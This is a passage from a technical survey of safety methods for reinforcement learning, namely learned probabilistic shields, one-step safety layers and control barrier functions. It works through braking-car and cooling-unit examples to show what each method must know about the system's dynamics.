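The drone's 100 flights rule out further outcomes only if p_min is above about 0.14, because the lower limits for open air and the edge add up to 0.86. If all 100 flights had ended in open air, the lower limit would be 0.964 and a p_min of 0.04 would be enough. For a p_min of 0.001, the designer would need about 3,700 flights, all with the same outcome.

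Both kinds of knowledge are claims about the dynamics. A game-based shield also requires a known graph. A known p_min excludes rare events by assumption, and these are often the ones that worry engineers, so it is a stronger requirement than it looks. For example, a gust that occurs once in a million flights violates a p_min of 0.001 but will almost certainly not appear in the samples.

### Where the samples come from

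To fill in the intervals, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state of a simulator. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the grid with 225 cells and five actions would take 22.5 million transitions, many of them next to bombs. A simulator can run these easily, but a real drone would have to fly towards the building thousands of times before it had a shield to prevent a crash. Any error in the simulator also affects the intervals. If the simulated wind is gentler than the real wind, more samples give narrower intervals around the wrong probabilities.

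The method also needs a finite abstraction, and a stricter one than a game-based shield does. All the real states that share an abstract state must have the same probabilities of moving to each other abstract state. The braking car from the previous section fails this requirement if the speed cells are 1 m/s wide. It loses 0.8 m/s per step, so a car at 20.5 m/s leaves its cell when it brakes and a car at 20.9 m/s does not. If the samples start evenly across the cell, the car leaves in 80 percent of them, and with enough data the interval narrows around 0.8. But no car in the cell has an 80 percent chance of leaving, because cars below 20.8 m/s always leave and the others never do.

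The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a simulator that can start in any state. It assumes a known graph, lets the agent learn from its ordinary starting state, and by default recomputes the shield from the agent's experience every 1,000 episodes. The difficulty is that a worst-case shield can't distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, so it blocks both, and the agent never collects the data that would show that an untried action is harmless.

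Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5 percent of its steps and pick any action at random. This helps it find better routes in some environments, but the shield does not protect it on those steps. Worst-case shields did not always produce safer policies either. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives had wider intervals. Only one of the three estimation methods that Brorholt and colleagues compare provides a guarantee from finite data, and they use a different one by default.

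Galesloot and colleagues use a fixed, previously recorded dataset, so they take no new risks to collect data. They too assume a known graph. If an action is rare in the dataset, its interval stays wide and the shield tends to block it. This can leave some states with no action below the threshold. In those states, they allow the actions closest to the threshold, but the theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that every state has an action below the threshold.

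### Learning the states as well

The methods above take the list of abstract states as given. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn it from data in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*. The designer only chooses which safety-relevant features to record, such as the terrain and whether a pit is next to the agent. The IOALERGIA algorithm arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them. The merged nodes become the model's states, and the observed frequencies become its transition probabilities.

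Because the model starts out empty, Tappler and colleagues must decide what to assume about actions the agent hasn't tried. During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the agent in the same state, so the shield doesn't block exploration. For the final shield, they assume that such an action leads to a violation. This caution applies only to actions with no data. If the agent has tried an action ten times without an accident, the model assigns an accident a probability of zero, as any maximum-likelihood model would.

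The learned model converges to the true one as the number of samples goes to infinity, but Tappler and colleagues state that there is no guarantee for a finite number. They also acknowledge that the agent must experience some violations before the shield can prevent them. They tested the method on 24 slippery gridworlds, in three layouts of eight sizes each. In two layouts, the shield made little difference on the smallest maps but reduced violations on the larger ones. In the third, it had almost no effect at any size. On the largest map of one layout, the number of violations still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training, possibly because some of the learned models lacked safety-relevant information.

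In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) drop the finite model. Their agent plays Atari games from raw images, and a neural network called a world model learns to compress the images into a short internal description and predict how that description changes. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures under the agent's current policy. If too many contain a safety violation, a learned backup policy takes over.

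Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the simulated futures estimate the violation probability over the next n steps to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. This requires at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) futures. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 738, which is feasible to simulate. The theorem also requires the model's one-step predictions to be within ε/n of the truth in every state, measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With n = 20, the model's error may be at most 0.005, and simulating more futures does not reduce this error.

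For a system with finitely many states, they show that (|S|²/α²) ln(2|A||S|/δ) tries of each action in each state are enough to reach this accuracy, where α is the permitted error, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For the 225-cell grid with α = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, that is about 22 billion tries per action in each state. The bound is very loose, and fewer tries would probably do. There is no comparable count for a world model trained on images, so the accuracy requirement remains an assumption. Even if it holds, the theorem covers only the estimate and does not establish that the backup policy can avoid the violation that the shield has predicted.

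The two researchers acknowledge that this trade loses the strict guarantees of classical shields. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extend the theorem to continuous states and actions under a similar bound on the model's error, and call its assumptions "non-trivial". In simulated navigation tasks, their shielded agents committed far fewer violations than an agent trained with a penalty for unsafe behavior. In the simplest task, the three versions of the shielded agent averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations over a million frames of training, compared with 24,996 for the penalized agent.

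## What does a safety layer's one-step model leave out?

A safety layer needs a much smaller model than a shield does. The model predicts only how far an action will move each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, in the next step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for machines such as data-centre cooling units. Operators of these machines often have logs of past measurements but can't describe mathematically the mix of people and software that produced them. A safety layer can still learn from these logs because it needs only single transitions.

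The one-step model has no term for how the system changes when the action is zero. In a system with momentum, that is most of the change from one step to the next. The designer has to compensate for the missing term by setting a margin around the limit by hand, and choosing that margin takes knowledge of the dynamics that the model doesn't contain.

### The model and the projection

Dalal and colleagues call each limited quantity a safety signal. For a signal c that must stay at or below a limit C, their model is

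c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state and a the action, which may have several components. A small neural network maps the state to g(s), which estimates how strongly each component of the action moves the signal. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted signal over recorded transitions. For their experiments, the researchers recorded an agent taking random actions and ended each episode when it broke a limit. In a real plant, they expect a cautious backup controller to take over at that point.

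The safety layer then replaces the agent's proposed action μ with the closest action that the model predicts to be safe. It minimises ½‖a − μ‖² subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i. If at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one limit forces a change, the solution takes three lines of code:

- For each signal, λᵢ = max(0, (cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀμ − Cᵢ) / gᵢ(s)ᵀgᵢ(s)).
- Pick the signal with the largest λᵢ.
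- The corrected action is a* = μ − λᵢgᵢ(s).

Suppose the air in a data centre is at 26 °C and must not exceed 27 °C. According to the model, cutting fan speed by one unit adds 0.6 degrees and cutting water flow by one unit adds 0.8. The agent proposes to cut both by 2 units, which gives a prediction of 28.8 °C, 1.8 degrees over the limit. Since gᵀg is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, λ is also 1.8. The layer reduces the cuts to 0.92 and 0.56, which lowers the prediction to the 27 °C limit.

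The formula can fail when two limits matter at once. If a ball in a corner has room to move 0.2 to the right and 0.3 upwards, and the agent proposes to move it by 1 in both directions, the two values of λ are 0.8 and 0.7. The formula corrects only the rightward movement, so the ball still overshoots the upper limit by 0.7. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their experiments. For systems with intersecting limits, they suggest merging signals, for example into the distance to the nearest wall.

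The formula provably solves the optimisation problem if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active. That problem uses the model's prediction in place of the real next state, so the proof does not guarantee safety when the prediction is wrong. The problem also places no bounds on the action, so the formula can return an action beyond the machine's limits.

### No violations in four simulated tasks

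Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, it controls the thrust of a ship that must reach a target without touching the walls. They pretrained the model on 1,000 random-action episodes per task and then trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the layer attached, using ten random seeds.

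With the layer, the agent never violated a constraint in any task, whatever the random seed. The researchers also tried reward shaping, which penalises the agent for coming close to a boundary. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation with every one. The layer also sped up learning. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing and starting again.

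When they recorded data by holding a single random action for a whole episode, instead of choosing a new one at each step, the model's predictions became more accurate but, to their surprise, the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that varied data matter more than a low regression error.

### The model and the braking car

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formula. Take the car from the first section, which is d metres from a wall, moves at speed v and chooses an action every 0.1 s. Let a be its acceleration towards the wall, so full braking is a = −8 m/s². The safety signal is −d, because signals have upper limits. The real next distance and the model's prediction are

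- real: d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a
- model: d′ ≈ d − g(s)a

At a = 0, the model predicts no change in distance, whatever the network's weights. But at 20 m/s the car moves 2 m closer, and full braking reduces this by only 4 cm. The model can learn the 4 cm effect of braking, but it cannot represent the 2 m of drift, which is the change that happens without any action. The cooling example has the same gap. If the servers suddenly become busy and the agent leaves the fans alone, the model still predicts 26 °C.

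The car's next distance is an exactly linear function of the action plus a constant, and the model lacks the constant. In their survey of state-wise safety, Zhao and colleagues list the safety layer among the methods with a guarantee during training, given linear cost functions, but object that linearised dynamics don't hold for most real systems. That objection doesn't explain the problem here, because the car's dynamics are linear in the action.

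More data can't supply it. If the training actions are spread evenly around zero and don't depend on the speed, the best fit is g = 0.005, which is the action's true effect, and the 2 m remain as prediction error. If the actions are not centred on zero, the fit can be much worse. Suppose the agent controls only the brake, with a deceleration u spread evenly between 0 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the best fit then predicts that each unit of braking brings the car 0.37 m closer to the wall, because the regression attributes the drift to the brake. A layer with this model would respond to a nearby wall by releasing the brakes. The Spaceship tasks avoid this because their random actions, which range from −1 to 1, average zero.

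The missing drift may also explain the surprising result about held actions. If a car starts from rest and holds the acceleration a for 2.5 s, its speed is 2.5a, and it covers 0.255a in the next step. Because the speed is proportional to the action, a model with g = 0.255 predicts this distance perfectly. But changing the action at that moment would change the distance by only a fiftieth of what the model predicts, so a layer that relied on it would brake far too gently.

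### What the margin has to contain

Even with the correct value g = 0.005, the layer needs a margin m, so that it enforces d ≥ m instead of d ≥ 0. The layer then lets the car coast until it is less than m from the wall, and commands full braking once it is 4 cm past that point. At its top speed of 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m between checks, so it may be 2 m inside the margin when the layer first brakes. It then needs 25 m to stop, so m must be at least 27 m.

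On a wet road, where the braking deceleration is 6 m/s², the margin must be at least 35.3 m. To choose a safe margin, the designer must know the top speed, the time step and the braking deceleration.

Adding the drift to the model would reduce the required margin only from 27 to 25 m, because a layer that predicts one step ahead still needs a margin that covers the whole stopping distance.

A fixed margin is also a crude substitute for a control invariant set, because it has to be wide enough for the highest speed. At 2 m/s the car can stop in 0.25 m, but a layer with a 27 m margin will stop it 26 m or more from the wall. A 1 m margin would let the car come closer but protect it only up to about 3.3 m/s.

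Dalal and colleagues write that the constraints can be satisfied despite inertia "given reasonable slack" in the limits, and they set this slack by hand. The ball has to stay at least 0.1 from the edges of a region 1 wide, and the spaceship at least 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 wide, so that the layer begins to correct the ship a few steps before it would touch a wall.

In the Ball tasks, the action is the velocity itself, so a zero action leaves the ball almost where it is and the missing drift matters little. The spaceship has momentum, like the car, yet its margin of 0.05 is the smaller one, though the two margins are not directly comparable because the speeds and forces differ. No ships crashed, so 0.05 was enough for the speeds they reached in these tests. If a ship arrived twice as fast with the same thrust, its stopping distance would roughly quadruple, and the designer could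 not tell from the learned model that the margin should be wider.

### Later tests

Other researchers have had less success with safety layers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, tested one on a simulated Safety Gym task in which a robot must push a box to a goal while avoiding obstacles. They trained the cost model on a million random steps, but the agent did no better than their own method on either reward or safety. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function. The comparison covers only one task, though, and their own method had more information, because it plans paths around obstacles whose positions it receives from a sensor.

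*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader test. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation after training, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | What counts as a violation | No safety method | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | exceeding a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 |
| Pole on a cart | rotating too fast | 12.9 | 7.0 |
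| Quadrotor | leaving the permitted area | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Safety Gym robot | entering a hazard | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Robot arm | hitting the wrong cube | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Car | colliding or leaving the road | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The layer reduced violations in every task, though only negligibly in Safety Gym, and never eliminated them. It did worse at its original purpose, preventing violations during training. Over all of training, the robot arm violated its constraint on 12.9 percent of steps with the layer and 12.4 percent without it.

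Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to errors in the linear approximation and to a one-step correction that is "myopic for future risks". The method was also at a disadvantage because they used a signal that is 1 for an unsafe transition and 0 for every other, whereas Dalal and colleagues used distances. A signal that stays 0 as the robot approaches a hazard gives no warning, and the designer cannot use it to set a safety margin.

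Looking further ahead does not fully solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues propose a layer that corrects actions using an estimate of all future costs. With this correction alone, the agent violated the constraint on 39 percent of steps in the speed-limit task, more than with the original safety layer. The rate fell to 0.6 percent only when they also trained the policy to avoid future costs.

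In *GUARD*, a benchmark with eight types of robot, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that the linear cost model worked well for a drone and a three-jointed arm but failed for a four-legged robot with eight motors, where it led to much higher costs. They blame the legged robot's strongly nonlinear dynamics. This is plausible, but their version of the model also lacks a drift term, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Their simulated drone suits a model without drift, because a zero action exactly balances gravity.

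### Adding drift, error margins and foresight

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, built a one-step layer that does include drift. It limits the tilt of a simulated quadrotor to 60 degrees. The layer predicts the direction of gravity, as seen from the drone, as a constant plus a matrix times the motor torque. The constant and the matrix come from known equations of motion instead of a fit to data. Another constraint requires a combined measure of tilt error and rotation speed to shrink over time. The layer allows several constraints to be active at once. With five constraints and three torques, it can check all 26 possible combinations of active constraints at every step.

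The matrix in this model is proportional to the square of the time step, as is the effect of braking on the car's next distance, while the drift is proportional to the time step. Running the filter faster therefore further reduces its influence on the next state relative to the drift. At 20 m/s, the car's drift is 50 times the effect of full braking with a step of 0.1 s, and 500 times with a step of 0.01 s.

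On the path used for training, the drone never exceeded its roll limit. When Cesareo and colleagues started it far from the path, its roll reached 99.9 degrees, compared with 116.9 degrees for an agent trained without a safety layer. The drone exceeded the limit even though the solver found a torque that satisfied every constraint at each step. One likely reason is that the optimisation does not limit the torque, so the solver can return a torque that the motors cannot deliver.

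A safety layer can instead add a margin for prediction error. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) predicts the next state, surrounds the prediction with an error region, and keeps adjusting the region's size based on recent errors. The real next state falls inside this region with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming the adjustment keeps the error rate close to δ. This margin covers errors in predicting the next step, but not the car's stopping distance.

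Some constraints respond to an action only after a delay. In discrete time, control engineers call the number of steps in this delay the constraint's relative degree. If a simulator updates the car's position using only its old speed, braking has no effect on the next distance, and the relative degree is 2. A safety layer trained on such a simulator would have nothing to learn, since the correct g is zero. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) deal with the delay by changing the policy instead of correcting its actions. They force the policy to be linear plus a constant in a region around the unsafe states, and use this region to remove the system's momentum before the system reaches the limit. They prove that the constraint holds for deterministic systems, and test the method on an inverted pendulum and a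 simulated space shuttle landing.

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) combines all three additions. Its learned model is z′ = Az + Bu + c + w, where z is the state or a learned description of it, u is the action, c is a constant drift and w is an error of at most ε in each component. The matrix A adds the part of the drift that depends on the state, such as the distance a car covers at its current speed. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that keeps the predicted states within the limits over several steps, then applies only the first action.

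The errors accumulate over these steps, so the filter tightens the limits more for predictions further ahead. For the braking car, an ε of 0.01 (1 cm in distance and 1 cm/s in speed) adds up to 0.55 m over the 25 steps the car needs to stop from 20 m/s. An ε of 0.1 adds up to 5.5 m. The designer can calculate these allowances from the model and the error bound instead of guessing a fixed margin.

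In a short companion paper, *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (2026), the same researchers report violations during training for three simulated robots. They compared two versions of the filter with four other methods, but not with the original safety layer. A one-legged robot had 172 or 193 violations, depending on the version, compared with 459 under the best of the other methods. A running robot had 7 or 26, compared with 122, and a four-legged robot had 111 or 162, compared with 1,221.

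These reductions are large, but some violations remain. Ambadkar and colleagues call their guarantee "model-relative". It holds only if the model's error stays below ε, which they take from held-out data, and the optimisation has a solution. When there is no solution, a backup policy takes over. The violation counts don't show which condition failed.

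## What must be known to enforce a control barrier function?

The designer of a control barrier function (CBF) has to know more about the system's dynamics than the designer of a safety layer, because the CBF's safety proof treats the model as exact. The condition that every action must meet includes a drift term, which a safety layer's one-step model leaves out. The function itself is non-negative only where some action can still keep the system safe, whereas a safety layer's designer has to allow for future danger by adding a margin by hand.

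### The condition and the quadratic program

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory for control-affine systems, whose dynamics have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The dot means rate of change over time. The drift f(x) is how the state x changes when the action u is zero, and g(x) is how strongly each component of the action changes the state. Both can be complicated functions of the state, but the action must enter linearly.

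The designer chooses a function h that is non-negative on the set to be kept. As the state moves, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu), where the gradient ∇h lists the slope of h in each direction of the state. The filter allows an action only if

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If some available action meets this condition in every state, h is a CBF.

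On the boundary of the set, h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and h cannot fall. Inside the set, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α(h) = κh, for example, h never drops below h(0)e^(−κt), which stays positive. The proof uses a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s and requires a non-zero gradient on the boundary. If the gradient were zero there, ḣ would be zero whatever the system did, so any motion would satisfy the condition.

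The filter solves a quadratic program to change the agent's proposed action u₀ as little as possible. It minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the CBF condition, which is linear in u, so a computer can solve the program quickly at every time step. If the action has no limits, the solution is a projection like the safety layer's, with the drift ∇h·f included.

For the car, let u be the brake setting, from 0 (coasting) to 1 (full braking). The model is ḋ = −v and v̇ = −8u, and the function is h = d − v²/16, the distance left over after a full stop. Its gradient is (1, −v/8), so ḣ = −v + vu, and the condition becomes

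u ≥ 1 − κh/v

The quadratic program picks the larger of the agent's brake setting and this bound. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, h is 5 m. The filter then requires at least 75 percent braking with κ = 1 per second, but still lets the car coast with κ = 4. At the same speed and 25 m from the wall, h is zero and every κ requires full braking. κ therefore determines how early the filter starts to brake, but not the last point at which the car can stop.

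Ames and colleagues contrast this condition with earlier ones that required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. Those earlier conditions would force the car to brake fully at any distance from the wall, because its margin could never shrink.

### What the filter has to know

To enforce the condition, the designer needs four things:

- f and g, as far as they affect h. The filter uses only the products ∇h·f and ∇h·g, so it can ignore any part of the dynamics that does not change h.
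- The limits of the actuators, such as the strongest available braking.
- The current state, because the filter evaluates h, f and g there.
- A function h whose set really is control invariant under those limits.

The last item is usually the hardest. If the action has no limits, h qualifies as a CBF whenever ∇h·g is never zero, because a large enough action can always increase h. For example, h = d − v/2 lets the car come within 10 m of the wall at 20 m/s. At that point the condition requires a deceleration of 40 m/s², five times what the brakes can deliver, so h is not a CBF for the real car, though it would be if braking were unlimited.

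Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct h with the limits built in. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, predicts the path it would produce from the current state, and defines h as the lowest value the constraint reaches along that path. Under full braking, the car stops d − v²/16 metres from the wall, which equals its h. Defining h therefore requires the braking deceleration, even before the filter uses f or g.

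In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a filter based on this idea on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter simulates a level 180-degree turn from the jet's current state to calculate how much margin the turn would leave. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn, giving the turn more weight as the margin shrinks. The blend does not need the gradient of h, but it does need a model that can predict the whole manoeuvre.

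### When the action does not appear in ḣ

The constraint itself does not work as the barrier function for the car. Setting h = d gives ḣ = −v, which does not contain the brake setting. The condition becomes v ≤ κd, and the filter can do nothing at any given moment to make it true.

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines relative degree, for continuous time, as the number of times one must differentiate h before the action appears. The distance d has relative degree 2 because the brakes affect it only by changing the speed. Limits on a robot's position generally have relative degree 2 as well. One example is the limits on where a two-legged robot's foot lands when Ames and colleagues make it walk on stepping stones.

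Xiao and Belta's solution is a chain of conditions. For relative degree 2 and linear functions α, the chain is

- ψ₁ = ḣ + k₁h
- ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + k₂ψ₁ ≥ 0

The filter enforces the second line, which contains the action. This keeps ψ₁, and therefore h, non-negative, but only if both start non-negative. For the car, ψ₁ = k₁d − v, so a car that starts closer to the wall than v/k₁ has no guarantee, even though it has not hit the wall.

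The designer must still know the actuator limits when using the chain. When ψ₁ is zero, the condition requires a deceleration of at least k₁v. At 20 m/s, brakes that deliver 8 m/s² allow a k₁ of at most 0.4 per second, and the car must then stay at least 50 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. Replacing k₁h with √(16h) turns ψ₁ ≥ 0 into d ≥ v²/16 and reduces the distance to 25 m, but the 16 is twice the braking deceleration, so the designer has to know that deceleration. Xiao and Belta found that their simulated results depended heavily on the choice of these functions.

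Higher-order conditions also require the model to describe correctly how the drift changes from one state to the next, because the second derivative of h contains the slope of f. Suppose a boat approaches a dock at 2 m/s, and the model leaves out a current that rises from 0 to 0.1 m/s over 10 cm. The error in the boat's velocity is at most 0.1 m/s, but the error in its acceleration is about 2 m/s². A bound on the error in f therefore does not bound the error in acceleration.

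Specifying a relative degree makes a claim about the dynamics. In an example from *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026), the action's effect on the second derivative is −z₁, where z₁ is a state variable. When z₁ = 0, the action has no effect on that derivative, and no choice of the functions α fixes the condition there.

A model that leaves out a delay can also have the wrong relative degree. If the car's brakes need time to build up force, the deceleration becomes a third state variable, and the pedal no longer appears in the first derivative of h = d − v²/16. If the brakes do nothing for the first 0.2 s, a car that starts to brake 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s covers 4 m before it slows down, and hits the wall at 8 m/s.

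### How model error enters the condition

Let f and g be the functions in the nominal model, and let the real dynamics be f + Δf and g + Δg. Substituting the real dynamics into the rate of h gives

true ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu) + ∇h·(Δf + Δg·u)

The first term is the predicted rate of change of h, which the filter keeps at or above −α(h). The second term is the model error, which the prediction leaves out. Only the error's component along the gradient of h matters, and it endangers the system only when it is negative. The part with Δg grows with the size of the action, so it can be largest when the filter makes its largest corrections.

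On the wet road from the first section, the filter assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s², but they deliver only 6. The drift is correct, so Δf is zero. At full braking the real v̇ is −6 instead of −8, an error of +2 m/s². The car is 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so h = 25 − 400/16 = 0 and the filter commands full braking:

- The predicted rate is −20 + 20 = 0, which meets the condition.
- The slope of h with respect to speed is −20/8 = −2.5 seconds, so the model error contributes −2.5 × 2 = −5 m/s.
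- The true rate is −5 m/s.

The car leaves the set at once and, as before, hits the wall at 10 m/s. The filter calculates correctly, and the quadratic program has a solution when the car is at the boundary. An instant later, h is negative and the condition requires more than full braking, so the program has no solution.

Braking earlier reduces the damage but does not prevent the crash. With κ = 1 the filter begins to brake 45 m from the wall. Full braking from there would stop the car in time on this wet road, but the filter brakes only as hard as its model requires. On the real road its commands give ḣ = −0.25v − 0.75κh, which is still negative when h reaches zero, so the car crosses the boundary of the set at about 12 m/s and hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

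The F-16 tests involved a much milder model error. Singletary and colleagues model the g-force on the pilot as following the command with a simple lag, which cannot overshoot, so they limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within these limits, but the measured g-force exceeded them by a fraction of a g. The researchers attribute this to the actuators, whose real response evidently differed from the simple lag. All fourteen flight tests succeeded by the researchers' criteria, so the error did little harm.

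*A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the condition's reliability depends on the model because f and g appear explicitly in it. The safe set can also depend on the model, as in the car example, where the wrong braking figure made the set too large. If an engineer corrected g to 6 m/s² but kept h = d − v²/16, the filter would correctly calculate ḣ = −5 m/s at the boundary but have no action that could prevent it.

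### The robustness a CBF already has

A CBF can tolerate some model error without modification. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) show why in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Just outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the condition requires h to rise. If an error pushes the system out of the set, the system therefore moves back towards it.

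If the error is small enough and shrinks to zero as the state approaches the original set from outside, that set stays invariant. If the error does not shrink to zero but has a small enough bound, the system stays in or returns to a slightly larger set, whose size grows with the bound.

In the example, a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap between them and v is the following car's speed. The model assumes a flat road. A downhill slope of 10 percent adds about 0.98 m/s² to the car's acceleration, and so adds −1.8 × 0.98 = −1.77 m/s to ḣ. With κ = 5, the condition offsets this error once h has fallen to −1.77/5, or about −0.35 m. In the simulation the gap was never more than 0.3525 m too short, just inside the theoretical bound of 0.3532 m. With κ = 1 the bound would be 1.77 m. A larger κ reduces the violation but requires harder braking.

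This protection requires that the condition can be met in a region outside the set as well as inside it. Xu and colleagues put no limit on the brakes, so their car can always brake harder. The car approaching the wall has limited brakes. Outside its set, even full braking gives a predicted ḣ of zero, but the condition requires a positive ḣ. The function h = d − v²/16 therefore has none of this robustness, because it describes the largest set that the car can stay in.

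A smaller safe set provides a reserve for correcting errors. If the designer computes h assuming that the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 6 m/s², but they can actually do so at 8 m/s², full braking at 20 m/s increases h at 6.7 m/s. Designers can use robust barrier conditions to calculate how much reserve a stated error bound requires.

An early type of CBF used a function, such as 1/h, that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Xu and colleagues point out that such a function cannot guide the system back once it has crossed the boundary, because there are "two sides of zero" but only one side of infinity. If an error makes the CBF condition impossible to meet, the required action also grows without limit.

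### Between one update and the next

The safety proof for a control barrier function assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. Real controllers compute an action and hold it for a fixed period. The barrier condition can hold at the start of a period and fail before the end, even with a perfect model.

Suppose the car has good brakes and its filter updates every 0.1 s with κ = 20. At 26 m from the wall and 20 m/s, h is 1 m, so the condition requires u ≥ 1 − 20/20 = 0 and the filter lets the car coast. After 0.1 s of coasting, as in the first section, the car can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at 4 m/s even with full braking.

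Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive several corrections. Their least restrictive one, written for an h that is non-negative on the safe set, is

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

T is the length of a period, γ is a setting of at most 1, and η is an upper bound on how quickly ḣ can fall during the period. The first term prevents the filter from choosing actions predicted to use up more than the whole margin in one period. The second allows for the possibility that h starts to fall faster while the controller holds its action.

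For the car, ḣ never falls while the brake setting is constant, so η is zero and the correction only limits κ to 1/T, or 10 per second. With κ at that limit, the filter requires half braking at 26 m. After 0.1 s the car is 24.02 m from the wall and needs 24.01 m to stop.

In general the designer has to find η by bounding the second derivative of h over every state the system could reach within a period. A loose bound can make the filter useless. Breeden and colleagues simulated a small vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units, and calculated how wide a strip of the safe set each method's correction might rule out. With a period of 0.1 s, the strip was about 10⁴² units wide for an older method and 0.013 units wide for their new condition. The width for the new condition shrinks with the square of the period, so updating ten times as often makes the strip a hundred times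 narrower.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives by comparing the current value of the barrier function h with its predicted value at the next update, with a margin to cover the time in between. This removes the need to know the relative degree, but the model must predict the state a full sampling period ahead.

### When the state is measured with error

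The filter also needs the true state, but sensors only estimate it. If the car's distance sensor reads 2 m too long, the filter acts as though the wall were 2 m further away. The car can then hit the wall at up to 5.7 m/s, even though the model of its brakes is correct.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, correct the condition for an estimate x̂ that is within a known distance ε of the true state:

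∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

The filter evaluates f, g and h at x̂. L₁ is the sum of the steepest slopes of ∇h·f and α(h), and L₂ is the steepest slope of ∇h·g. Each term differs from its true value by at most its steepest slope times ε.

If only the car's distance reading is uncertain, the correction adds 2 m to the stopping distance, as the shield did. If the speed reading is also uncertain, the filter's estimate of how much a given brake setting will raise h can be wrong too, so part of the correction grows with the action. If ε is too large, no action may satisfy the corrected condition.

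Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. When they shifted the measured tilt by 0.2, the ordinary CBF filter let the machine leave its safe set, but the corrected filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run the estimation error reached 0.201, slightly more than the assumed ε of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly apply. They also estimated the steepest slopes from neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss steeper slopes in between.

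*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) gives a newer correction that can be computed without knowing ε. It requires ḣ to exceed −α(h) by an amount that grows with ‖∇h·g‖, the strength of the action's effect on h. In the paper's simulation of a robot in a corridor, the ordinary filter failed with a state error of only 0.1, while suitable versions of the new filter kept the robot inside. The designer still needs a bound on the error to work out which set the guarantee covers. The corrected condition is certain to have a solution only if the action has no limits. For the car 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the condition would require more than full braking.

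## What do robust conditions and input-to-state safety guarantee?

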